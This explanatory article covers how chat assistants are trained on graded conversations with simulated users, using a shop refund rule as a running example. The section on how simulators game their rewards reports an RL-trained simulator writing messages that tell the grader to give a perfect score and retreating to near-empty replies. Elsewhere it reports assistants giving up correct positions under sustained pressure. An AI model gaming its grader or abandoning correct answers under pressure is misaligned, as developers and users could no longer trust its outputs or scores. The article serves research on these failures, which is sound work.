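# Simulated users and branched conversations for producing graded training dialogues

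## How dialogue models are trained on graded conversations

A chat assistant is a language model trained to give useful replies. Some of that training uses whole conversations, because many faults show up only when a user replies to the assistant. Phan, Huynh and colleagues point out in *MIMESIS* (2026) that conversations with people are costly to collect, hard to repeat under the same conditions and hard to scale. Developers therefore often have a second language model write the user's side. A grader, usually a third model, scores the conversations against written criteria, and the developers use the scores to adjust the assistant.

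Most of the field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is trained on the scores it gets. A *turn* is one message from one side. The assistant being trained is the *policy*, a rule that maps the conversation so far to a next reply. The model that plays the user is the *simulated user*, or *simulator*. It may be an ordinary assistant model told to act as a customer, or a model trained on what real users wrote. A *rollout* is all or part of a conversation between the policy and the simulator.

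*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. Each rollout had at most five user messages and five replies, a limit that covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The simulator, but not the policy, received a short description of what the user wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. Goals and facts that only the simulator has are called the *hidden intent*. Withholding them from the policy is realistic, since people seldom put everything they want into a first message, and it gives the policy a reason to ask questions.

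Simulated users predate language models of this kind. Researchers began using statistical models of callers to train spoken-dialogue systems in the late 1990s. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) lists work from 1997 onwards, and *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) applied the idea to an air-travel information service. Researchers simulated callers because, then as now, a fixed set of recorded dialogues contains only the strategies the system used at the time, while a simulated caller can respond to new ones.

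### A refund and four criteria

Take a shop whose assistant may not refund purchases older than 30 days. A customer asks for a refund on something she bought 41 days ago. She gives the date only if the assistant asks for it, and after a refusal she may press twice. The date and her readiness to press belong to the hidden intent. The shop wants an assistant that

- (a) establishes the date before deciding,
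- (b) states the rule correctly,
- (c) keeps to the rule if pressed, and
- (d) offers a permitted alternative, such as store credit, if it refuses.

A written list like this is a *rubric*, and the model or person who applies it is the *grader*. The grader often knows more than the policy. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the grading models read the hidden intent along with the whole conversation, so they could check whether the assistant had served a goal the user never spelled out. Similarly, a grader for the shop who knows the purchase date can recognise a lucky guess. An assistant that refuses without asking when the customer bought the item reaches the right outcome but still fails (a).

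Criterion (c) takes some care to apply, because an assistant that grants the refund in its first reply has broken the rule without being pressed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) includes a rubric that makes this distinction for agents handling cancellations, rebookings and refunds. The rubric counts a violation as driven by persuasion only if the agent gives the user the forbidden thing they asked for after they have argued for it. An immediate, mistaken cancellation counts as an unrelated error. The two faults probably need different training examples, because in one the assistant never applies the rule and in the other it applies the rule and then drops it.

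*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) includes a conversation similar to the refund case. A simulated customer complains about a food order, refuses to send a photo and insists on a full refund. The model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on customer-service dialogues, declines to give immediate compensation without the photo and passes the request on for ordinary review. It scored 12 out of 12 for logic and 26 out of 28 for speech, but the customer's satisfaction was only 2 out of 5. A single transcript selected for display is weak evidence of how often the model resists such pressure, but the gap between the scores shows why a shop with a refund rule would not want to train on customer satisfaction alone.

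### Why pressure takes several turns to test

A grader can check criteria (a) and (b) early in the conversation, but can check (c) only after the customer has objected to a refusal. An assistant may hold firm after one objection and give in after the next.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a short test misses. A language model played a user who was confidently wrong, either about a fact or in assuming a stereotype. After each reply, the simulated user wrote a new one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 exchanges. A grading model scored every reply from 4 (holds the correct position and rejects the user's premise) down to 0 (asserts the premise as true). The first 0 counted as a collapse and ended the run.

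On 100 questions built on stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on none within five exchanges, 10 within ten, and 20 within 25, so a five-exchange test would have missed every collapse. On 100 questions that assumed a false fact, its collapse rate rose from 25% within five exchanges to 65% within 25, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 51% to 97%. These counts are cumulative and cannot fall as conversations get longer, so what matters is the size of the increase.

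The numbers do not apply directly to a shop, because the factual questions include a few that the model got wrong in its first reply (2% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the simulated user was instructed never to concede, which few customers would keep up for 24 messages. Two other results are more relevant to the refund case. Challenges that responded to the model's latest reply produced substantially more collapses than challenges written in advance. Where Tang and colleagues could read the model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. A first reply that states the 30-day rule correctly is therefore weak evidence of what the assistant will do after the second complaint.

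### From conversations to training data

To train for criterion (c), a developer might choose a fixed opening for the conversation, called the *prefix*, which could run up to the customer's first objection. She chooses a simulator and gives it the purchase date and the instruction to press at most twice. Then she runs the policy and the simulator from the prefix several times. Both models generate text partly at random, so the continuations, called *branches*, differ. The grader scores every branch with the rubric, and a training step makes the policy more likely to write what it wrote in the good branches. Many systems leave out the shared prefix and generate each conversation from the beginning of the task, but they grade and train in much the same way.

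A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes these probabilities, and common methods differ in how they use a score to do so.

#### Keeping the good conversations

The simplest method is to discard the poorly graded conversations and apply supervised fine-tuning to the rest, which raises the probability of each token the assistant wrote. *WRIT* (2026) describes this procedure for service agents. A simulated user and an agent converse under a company's written rules, and only correct, complete dialogues go into the training set.

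Some filtering needs no rubric. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) took the commands that the assistant had sent to outside software, such as an order database, and ran them and a known correct sequence separately from the same starting point. It kept a dialogue only if both runs left the software in the same final state. Tasks that only look things up don't change that state, so the paper also required the assistant's record to include the correct sequence. Of 12,490 simulated dialogues, 6,718 passed. In the refund case, such a check would catch a forbidden refund, but the shop would still need its rubric to catch an assistant that refused without asking for the date or misstated the rule while reaching the right outcome.

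Fine-tuning on a kept dialogue also reinforces whatever was wrong in it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which describes a model for use on people's own devices, therefore switches off training on the parts of a dialogue judged undesirable, even if the agent reached its goal. It drops a dialogue altogether if the agent failed, the text was incoherent or the simulated user stopped passing for a real one. No filter of this sort lets the model learn from the failures. A conversation in which the assistant gives in at the second complaint contains a useful lesson, but it is discarded.

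#### Preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does use the failures. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred, and train the model to favour the first. The method compares the policy, $\pi_\theta$, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

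$$
h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
$$

This number is positive if the policy now gives the answer a higher probability than the copy does, and negative if it gives a lower one. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\bigr)
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the dispreferred one, and pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence. Earlier methods trained a separate model to predict people's preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it, but DPO needs neither step.

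In the original work, people chose the better answer, and the dialogue tests covered only single replies. With graded conversations, the scores determine which answer is preferred. In the refund example, the prompt is the conversation up to the customer's second complaint, the preferred answer is a reply that keeps to the 30-day rule, and the dispreferred answer is one that grants the refund. The loss has no term for the size of the score difference, so a pair scored 4 and 3 counts as much as a pair scored 4 and 0.

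#### Comparing a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024, does use the size of the difference. The policy produces several rollouts of the same task, the grader scores them all, and each rollout receives an *advantage*, a measure of how far it lies above or below the others:

$$
A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}
$$

where $R_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the mean score of the group and $s$ is the group's standard deviation. In practice developers add a small constant to the denominator, as in the version that *ReMaRL* (2026) gives, so that the division still works if every score is the same.

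Suppose the shop's assistant handles the refund request four times, and the grader gives one point for each criterion met and none for a criterion that never came up. The mean score in this invented group is 2.25, and the standard deviation is about 1.48.

| What the assistant does | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the date, states the rule, holds through both complaints, offers store credit | a, b, c, d | 4 | +1.18 |
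| Does the same but offers no alternative | a, b, c | 3 | +0.51 |
| Asks the date, states the rule, offers no alternative, refunds after the second complaint | a, b | 2 | −0.17 |
| Refunds at once without asking | none | 0 | −1.52 |

Training raises the probability of the assistant's tokens in the first two rollouts and lowers it in the other two, with a stronger push where the advantage is further from zero. A cap keeps each update small. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1 in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. Developers can also penalize drift from a reference copy of the model, much as in DPO.

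Each score counts only relative to the others in its group, so training would push the policy away from a fairly good conversation that scored 3 if the other three scored 4. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the policy, whether the conversations were all excellent or all terrible. Developers therefore need tasks on which the policy succeeds only some of the time.

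The basic method gives every token the policy wrote in a rollout that rollout's advantage. The third assistant was right to ask for the date, but its question gets the same advantage of −0.17 as the refund it should have withheld. This partly evens out over many rollouts, since the question also appears in conversations that score well, but credit assignment remains imprecise in long dialogues.

### Leaving the user's words out of the loss

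A rollout contains text from two models, only one of which, the policy, is being trained. Phan and colleagues therefore keep the user's messages in the history the policy reads but exclude them from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They do the same with the output of software tools. Developers call this *masking*. If the user writes "I bought it 41 days ago", the policy can use that information in its next reply, but training does not push it toward or away from writing that sentence itself. Without masking, fine-tuning would teach the shop's assistant to write customers' complaints as well as answers to them.

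The same mask applies in supervised fine-tuning. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), the researchers first fine-tuned their models on 1,580 recorded dialogues with the user's words and the tool results masked. They then trained the models with GRPO on retail and airline service tasks, using groups of eight rollouts and a simulator with frozen weights.

The simulator still influences training when masking is used. Suh and colleagues describe the user as the part of the environment that determines which situation the policy faces next, and the policy earns its score in those situations. If the simulated customer accepts every refusal without complaint, no rollout will test criterion (c), and the policy can score highly without ever having to follow the rule under pressure.

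## How simulated users are built

How often a simulated customer complains about a refusal depends on how the developer built her. Formally, a simulated user is a probability distribution over the next user message. Let $g$ be the hidden intent and $h_t$ everything the two sides wrote before the user's $t$-th message:

$$
h_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})
$$

Here each $u$ is a message from the user and each $a$ a reply from the assistant. The simulator $q$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$ take turns:

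$$
u_t \sim q(\cdot \mid g, h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, u_t)
$$

Only the simulator is given $g$. If the developer also writes a *persona*, a description of who the user is or how she behaves, the simulator is given that too. $u_t$ can also be a signal that ends the conversation.

Because $q$ is a distribution, a simulator's messages should be plausible and should also match how often real users respond in each way. If 30 in 100 real customers would object to a certain refusal, a simulator that objects every time is a poor model of them, even if each objection sounds natural.

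Developers have several ways of obtaining $q$, and they differ mainly in how much human conversation goes into it.

### Prompting an assistant to play the user

The cheapest method is to prompt an ordinary assistant model to play the user, which requires no new human data. This is called a *role-play simulator*. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, works this way. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), each retail and airline task in τ-bench comes with a written instruction that gives the customer's goal and constraints, along with a database and company policies for the agent. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such instructions into tasks, requirements, preferences, facts about the user and rules for how the user behaves, such as revealing little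 about herself.

For the refund customer, the prompt might read:

1. You are a customer writing to a shop's chat assistant.
2. You want your money back for a kettle you bought 41 days ago.
3. Give the purchase date only if the assistant asks for it.
4. If the assistant refuses the refund, object, but no more than twice.
5. Write the way people type: short messages, the odd typo, one thing at a time.
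6. Stay the customer. Do not offer help or do the assistant's work.
7. When you have nothing more to ask for, write only END.

Lines 2 to 4 describe this customer. Lines 5 and 6 would be the same for any customer, and the developer needs them because the underlying model has learned to write like an assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave their role-play simulators instructions much like line 5. Those instructions mentioned typos, imperfect punctuation and people's laziness about typing, and warned against overdoing any of it.

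Models often fail to follow such prompts. Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, played the user, and sorted the failures. In 33% of the failures, the simulator confused or forgot part of its goal. In 23%, it contradicted information it had been given, for instance by inventing credit-card details for a user who was supposed to have none. In another 21%, the conversation ended too early or never ended. In the rest, the simulator ran out of turns (12%) or got stuck on one part of the goal (11%).

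In their opening example, which is close to the shop's problem, a simulated customer agrees to a refund in store credit, contrary to its goal. A customer who gives in like that doesn't test criterion (c).

Larger models of that generation, with up to 72 billion parameters, still failed on 10% to 40% of the parts of their goals. Mehri and colleagues had a language model keep a list of those parts, mark each one as done or not done after every turn, and show the list to the simulator before it wrote again. This raised the success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points, and training simulators to track the parts themselves raised it by up to 14.1 points.

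Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) prompted six assistant models to play users. On average, the models conveyed 77% to 86% of the parts of their intents, but GPT-5.6-Sol signalled an end in only half of its conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 22%. Prompted models also revealed their intent too early. GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed 70% to 77% of it in their first message, compared with 56% for real users.

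One remedy is for the developer to copy the first message, $u_1$, from a recorded conversation and have the model write $u_2$ onwards. This may help, since the first turn is also where Naous and colleagues found role-play models furthest behind a model trained on users' writing. The hidden intent has to fit the copied message, so the developer would normally derive it from the same recording. The later messages still come from the role-play model and may read as if a different person wrote them.

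### Personas

Simulated users with the same prompt differ only through the model's randomness. Giving them different personas makes them vary in chosen ways. A persona can be demographic ("a 68-year-old retired teacher") or behavioural ("be impatient and answer in a few words"), and some behavioural personas describe deliberately difficult users.

A demographic persona, such as a retired teacher, leaves the model to guess how that person would argue about a kettle. The guess may be poor. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier survey research showing that people who share a demographic profile can still hold sharply different opinions. A behavioural persona, such as an impatient customer, is closer to what the shop wants to test, but someone still has to decide how many of the customers should be impatient.

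#### Where the descriptions come from

Some developers have based simulated users on characters from Wikipedia or television series. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *UserLM-R1* that such characters are unlike real users and too similar to one another. They built 90,000 profiles from AlignX, a dataset extracted from Reddit in which each record holds a person's demographic information and 90 numbers describing their preferences. A language model turned each record into a character with a background, a personality and a style of expression, and people checked the results. The profiles start from real individuals, but these are Reddit users rather than, for example, a shop's customers, and the language model had to invent whatever the record lacked.

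Developers can also derive a persona from an existing conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *ODYSSIM* for chat logs that had no description of the speaker. A model wrote the description from the first 60% of each conversation, so that the persona could not reveal how the conversation ended. The full collection has 1.09 million distinct personas, but these are combinations of a much smaller set of attributes, including 414 occupations and 86 personality types. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the data over-represent English-language internet sources and Western settings.

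*MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a project on simulating Chinese-speaking users, refines the user's profile by trial and error. One model plays the user from a draft profile, a second compares the result with the real conversation, and the profile is revised to reduce the differences. In one example, a lawyer asks for help with promotional videos and mentions only in his last message that he once helped a friend recover 20,000 yuan in unpaid wages. The first profile lists this case as background, so a simulator would probably bring it up at once. The revised profile marks the case as hidden and sets out five stages, holding it back until the fourth.

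The revised profiles made the real users' messages somewhat easier to predict. Some of that gain may have come from details copied from the conversations, because the revising model had read them in full. A five-stage plan also suits the assistant from the original conversation. If a different assistant asks the lawyer about past successes in its first reply, a real lawyer would probably just answer.

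#### What a persona leaves open

Simulated users with different descriptions can still behave alike. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues in which language-model agents with distinct profiles converged on a narrow range of behaviour. One would expect this if the persona changes only the input to $q$ and the responses still reflect the habits of the same underlying model.

Wang and colleagues also compared three ways of describing a person to a simulator: some of the person's past messages, a persona that a model had summarised from those messages, or both. With the persona alone, the simulator wrote replies that a judging model found about as human as the others, but it was worse at reproducing what the person had actually said. A persona therefore seems to convey someone's manner better than their opinions or next request.

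#### Drift

Simulators can also lose their persona during a conversation, which researchers call *persona drift*. A simulator that starts as an impatient customer may be thanking the assistant for its patience ten messages later. Liu and colleagues found that training a simulator to write like a user does not prevent this. Their base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.74 out of 1 for keeping its persona over a whole conversation. Fine-tuning on real users' messages improved its individual messages, but its whole-conversation score fell to 0.68. Reinforcement learning on complete conversations then raised the whole-conversation score to 0.84. Language models did the scoring, but the fall after fine-tuning is still informative because a developer who looked only at single messages would have missed it.

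Zhang and colleagues tried to build a simulator that keeps its persona more reliably. It reasons before each message and updates explicit levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation, which it carries into the next turn. They tested simulators against agents that used false urgency, sunk costs and other tricks to talk users out of their goals. On their robustness measure, where lower is better, an ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 when it answered directly and 31.4 when it reasoned first. Much of the weakness of a small role-play simulator may therefore come from answering without reasoning first.

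### Training on what users wrote

A *trained simulator* has learned from records of real users. The usual method reverses the masking described earlier, so that the model learns to predict the user's messages and not the assistant's. For a conversation with $K$ user messages, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log q_\phi(u_t \mid g, h_t)
$$

where $\phi$ stands for the simulator's weights and $u_{K+1}$ is a special token that ends the conversation. Each conversation thus gives $K+1$ training examples, the last of which teaches the model when to leave.

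Naous and colleagues trained *UserLM-8b* this way on 343,951 English conversations from WildChat. They first removed near-duplicates, including one template that accounted for 81,196 conversations, and kept each user's conversations together so that no user appeared in both the training and test data. WildChat doesn't record what its users wanted, so they used GPT-4o to write a one-sentence description of the user's intent in each conversation.

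Naous and colleagues gave the simulator an intent that stated the user's overall goal without the particulars. Developers could not steer the simulator toward a task without an intent, and it repeated the text it had been given when the intent included every detail.

They tested UserLM-8b on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. One measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on real users' messages, against 36.3 for the assistant version of Llama 3 at the same size. The table compares UserLM-8b with GPT-4o, prompted to play a user, on six more specific tests.

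| Test | GPT-4o in role | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending where the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Average rating as human-written by an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying the user when asked to answer its own question | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
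| Keeping to its request when offered something else | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the fifth test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually tried to answer. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in role 80% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o, so the better assistant was not the better simulator in this test.

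UserLM models trained from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, predicted users better than those trained from an assistant. This advantage may depend on the amount of data. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 10 billion tokens from 62 sources, including forum threads and role-play as well as chat logs, and found little difference between the two starting points. Their 8-billion-parameter model predicted human messages in their own test data better than UserLM-8b, with a perplexity of 5.0 against 8.4. In a smaller model, leaving speaker descriptions out of training raised perplexity by 13%, so a simulator seems to need training in using personas too.

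#### The refund prompt again

A simulator like UserLM-8b would not need line 5 of the refund prompt, because it learned how people type from messages people wrote. It would not need line 6 either, and its end token would replace line 7. Line 1 would be shortened to part of the sentence that states the intent.

Lines 2, 3 and 4 have to stay, since no collection of past conversations contains this customer's purchase date or how willing she is to press her case. Unfortunately, UserLM-8b is least prepared to follow these lines because it was trained on one-sentence goals without specific details. That training didn't teach it to hold back a date until someone asks or to keep track of how many objections it has raised.

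Naous and colleagues tested three simulated users on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, running each task ten times with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They attribute the lower rate to more realistic conditions. UserLM-8b also made demands that were not in its instructions in 44% of conversations, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Many of these demands were harmless, such as a name for a function, but if a simulated customer asking for a refund invents a purchase date, criterion (a) becomes impossible to grade.

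Realism also cannot explain the whole drop in the assistant's score. Most of it came from mathematics, where the success rate fell from 85% to 46%. Every piece of information in those problems was necessary, but UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5% of the pieces on average, against 97.1% for GPT-4o, so the assistant sometimes lacked information it needed. Naous and colleagues had also restricted UserLM-8b for this experiment because its unrestricted output wasn't good enough. They blocked its end token, discarded messages of more than 25 words and stopped it from starting messages with certain words.

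Gul and colleagues later checked whole conversations for three faults: copying the intent word for word, repeating an earlier message and switching to the assistant's role mid-message. Only 48% of UserLM-8b's conversations were free of all three, compared with 56% for the simulator that Suh and colleagues trained on WildChat. Training a simulator to imitate users makes it sound like one, but neither model could be relied on to carry out an assignment.

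### Rewarding the simulator

Reinforcement learning can address this because it lets the developer score what the simulator does. Unlike the loss above, which rewards only the message the real user sent, it can also reward the many other messages that person could have sent. The hard part is choosing the score.

#### A judge that looks for the human

Wang and colleagues base the score on the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its answers from a person's. Their simulator imitates particular people. It reads the current conversation, some of a person's earlier messages and a persona summarised from those messages, then writes that person's next message.

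Training starts with a warm-up on real messages. For each message, Qwen3-8B writes short reasoning that could have led the person to send it. The simulator, also a Qwen3-8B, then learns by supervised fine-tuning to produce the reasoning followed by the message.

Reinforcement learning follows on separate examples. For each one the simulator writes four candidate messages. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, sees the person's history, one candidate and the message the person really sent, in random order, and decides which is the real one. After correcting for the order, its score $s$ runs from 1 (sure that the human message is human) to 7 (sure that the candidate is), so 4 means it can't tell. The reward is

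$$
r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}
$$

Suppose the four candidates score 2, 4, 5 and 7. Their rewards are 0.17, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67. GRPO, which compares each candidate with its group, turns these into advantages of −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82. The reward is capped at a score of 5, so the last candidate gets nothing extra for seeming more human than the real message. A separate penalty applies to messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

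Wang and colleagues compared the Turing reward with two others, one for similarity to the content of the real message and one for the probability the model gave that message. They tested all three on chat conversations from PRISM and discussions from Reddit, with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge. The Turing reward produced the most human-seeming messages on both datasets. Its messages were also about as close to the real content as those of the model trained for similarity. The similarity reward did not significantly improve human-likeness over the warm-up.

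The test with people is harder to interpret. Paid participants saw a person's history and two candidate messages and picked the one they thought was real. A perfect imitation would be picked half the time.

| How often people picked the model's message | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, the Turing reward took the simulator from recognisably artificial to being mistaken for a real user about half the time. In chat, people already couldn't tell the warm-up model from real users, and after the extra training they judged the simulator's messages to be real more often than the real ones. That change is statistically significant, but it isn't obviously a better imitation. Participants were also mostly less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at telling the two apart, so fooling them half the time is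 a fairly lenient test.

The Turing reward requires a real message for comparison, and one exists only for situations in the recorded data. A live conversation with a new assistant soon diverges from any recorded conversation.

#### A rubric for the user

Liu and colleagues avoid this limit by grading the simulated user with a rubric. They trained a reward model on experts' ratings to score each user message for human likeness, consistency with the persona and coherence with the conversation. Their simulator holds complete conversations with an assistant, and its reward is the average score of its messages. The method needs no real reply, so it works wherever the conversation goes. It also restored the simulator's consistency with its persona, which fine-tuning had weakened.

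But averaging can hide a serious mistake. A simulated refund customer might send four perfect messages and one that gives away the purchase date unasked. Even if that message scores 0, the conversation earns 0.8, although the slip has spoiled the test of criterion (a). A developer who cares about a few critical rules would do better to fail any conversation that breaks one.

#### Telling the simulator what to do next

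The third approach gives the developer control over each message. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder* (a different Wang and Zhang), split the simulator into a choice of action and a choice of words:

$$
q(u_t \mid p, h_t) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid p, h_t)\, q(u_t \mid p, h_t, z)
$$

Here $p$ is a profile of the user and $z$ is one of six actions: start a new task, amend the current one, supply information, correct the assistant, set its role or tone, or accept and move on. Ordinary imitation learns the whole sum at once, while the *UserIDA* system learns only the last factor and a developer or script supplies $z$.

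The training reward has to balance the quality of a message against whether it performs the requested action. When only some of the four candidate messages in a group perform the action, UserIDA lowers the scores of those that don't, just enough to put the highest of them 0.10 below the lowest score among those that do. A fixed bonus for the right action would not guarantee this order, because a well-written message that does the wrong thing can score high enough to outweigh the bonus.

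With supervised training alone, UserIDA performed the requested action 82.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning on quality alone brought its messages closer to what real users had written but lowered that rate to 80.7%, while the adjusted reward raised it to 86.6%. The same model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the training data, checked the action during training and did the final scoring. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time, so UserIDA may have learned some of that model's mistakes. Errors also add up over a conversation, and UserIDA performed every requested action in only 58% of multi-turn tests.

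This kind of control is attractive for the shop because a script could request an objection after each of the first two refusals and so test criterion (c) every time. The nearest of the six actions is correcting the assistant, which isn't quite the same as pressing for an exception to a correctly stated rule. The developer also has to decide how often customers object, which imitation would have based on data. A model that predicted the next action from the conversation so far matched the experts' labels 71% of the time.

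### How simulators game their rewards

A simulator trained with reinforcement learning can learn to score well without behaving more like a person. Zhou and colleagues saw this in several of their training tasks. In one, a language model graded social conversations on several qualities, including the relationship between the speakers. The simulator began inserting statements addressed to the grader, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. A detector found such statements in 20% to 25% of conversations. After Zhou and colleagues penalised the statements it caught, the detected rate fell almost to zero. Because they used the same detector to apply the penalty and measure the rate, some of the fall could be due to the detector missing more of these statements.

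In other tasks, the grader subtracted points for errors, so the simulator learned to send messages with almost no content to get wrong, such as "I'm fine". A simulated customer with this habit would never press for a refund. Zhou and colleagues replaced the error count with a rubric and, in one group of tasks, added rewards for matching the length and vocabulary of real messages. The collapse into near-empty messages then stopped.

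The cap in the Turing reward has a similar history. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that in early experiments the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as substantially more human than the real ones. The cap removes the incentive to do this, but it doesn't help the judge distinguish genuine signs of humanity from false ones.

Gul and colleagues give the most systematic account. They started from a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat and rewarded it for covering the intent, sounding natural, ending the conversation at the right time and avoiding the three faults described above. The score for avoiding faults multiplies the sum of the other three scores, so a conversation with any of the faults gets no reward. Because they expected the simulator to cover its intent by paraphrasing it, they gave it only a vague version and checked coverage against a detailed one.

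Naturalness was the hardest part to reward. Gul and colleagues trained a small model, a *discriminator*, to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, and rewarded the simulator for fooling it. In early experiments with a fixed discriminator, the simulator maximised this reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations. They solved this by retraining the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output, so that a trick stops raising the reward soon after it appears.

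The table shows how much the choice mattered. A conversation passed the naturalness test if at least one of three detectors classified it as real. It was usable if it also covered at least 80% of the intent, ended properly and had none of the three faults.

| Reward for naturalness | Passed as natural | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Language model rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
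| Language model picks the real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Three of the naturalness rewards made the simulator less natural than it was without one. The retrained discriminator produced by far the most usable conversations, and the final model, *UserLM-2.0*, conveyed 88% of its intents. Most of the gain was in following the assignment, and the pass rate for naturalness barely changed. The average score fell from 25.3% to 9.4% on the strictest detector, which was trained to recognise the particular simulator being tested, so UserLM-2.0 still has habits that a detector can learn.

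These results seem at odds with the apparent success of the Turing reward, which also uses a language model to pick out the real user. Differences in design could explain this, since Wang and colleagues' judge read the person's earlier messages and compared single replies, and their reward had a cap and a length penalty. But the two groups also measured success differently. Gul and colleagues used detectors trained on simulators' output, which can pick up regularities that no single message reveals. Wang and colleagues used a second language model and paid participants, either of which could miss a habit that shows up only across thousands of messages.

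## Uncooperative and adversarial simulated users

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still test very little if they describe an easy customer, so developers make some simulated users difficult on purpose. Papers call these users "non-collaborative" or "adversarial", and either word can cover three different kinds of behaviour.

An uncooperative user wants something legitimate but withholds information, digresses or loses patience. A second kind of user pressures the assistant to abandon a correct statement or a rule. A third asks for forbidden help, which the assistant should refuse no matter how the user behaves. Each kind tests something different in the refund case.

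| User | Example in the shop | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative | Answers a question about the date with a complaint about the packaging | (a) establishing the date, (d) still offering an alternative |
| Presses | Insists that the limit is 60 days, then demands an exception | (b) stating the rule correctly, (c) keeping to it |
| Seeks forbidden help | Asks for another customer's home address | None of the four criteria |

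The assistant should also respond to each user differently, asking the uncooperative customer again, not giving in to the one who presses, and refusing to give out the address. Under the shop's current rubric, an assistant could disclose the address and still score 4 out of 4. The shop would need to add a criterion and apply it to every reply, because a later refusal cannot undo a disclosure.

Real users are mostly difficult in the first way, and often without meaning to be. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to look for difficult behaviour in 2,155 conversations whose users had also reported their private thoughts. The most common kind, with 285 instances, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Adding requirements after the assistant had made progress came next (94), followed by not answering its questions properly (78). The model worked from a prepared list of behaviours,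 so the counts partly depend on what that list included. One of the 13 final categories is continuing to ask for something after the assistant has explained that it is unavailable, as the refund customer does.

### Scripting the difficulty

If a simulated customer never reveals the purchase date, no assistant can meet criterion (a), so good and bad assistants alike would lose marks. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, designed their simulator to avoid this. It can ask for unavailable services, digress, express impatience or send incomplete messages, but it still supplies everything the assistant needs to finish the task.

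In tests on τ-bench and MultiWOZ, a collection of service dialogues, strong agents did significantly worse with uncooperative simulated users. Each uncooperative behaviour exposed different weaknesses in the agents, including more invented information and conversations that broke down. The tasks remained solvable, so the developer can attribute most of the drop in performance to the agent.

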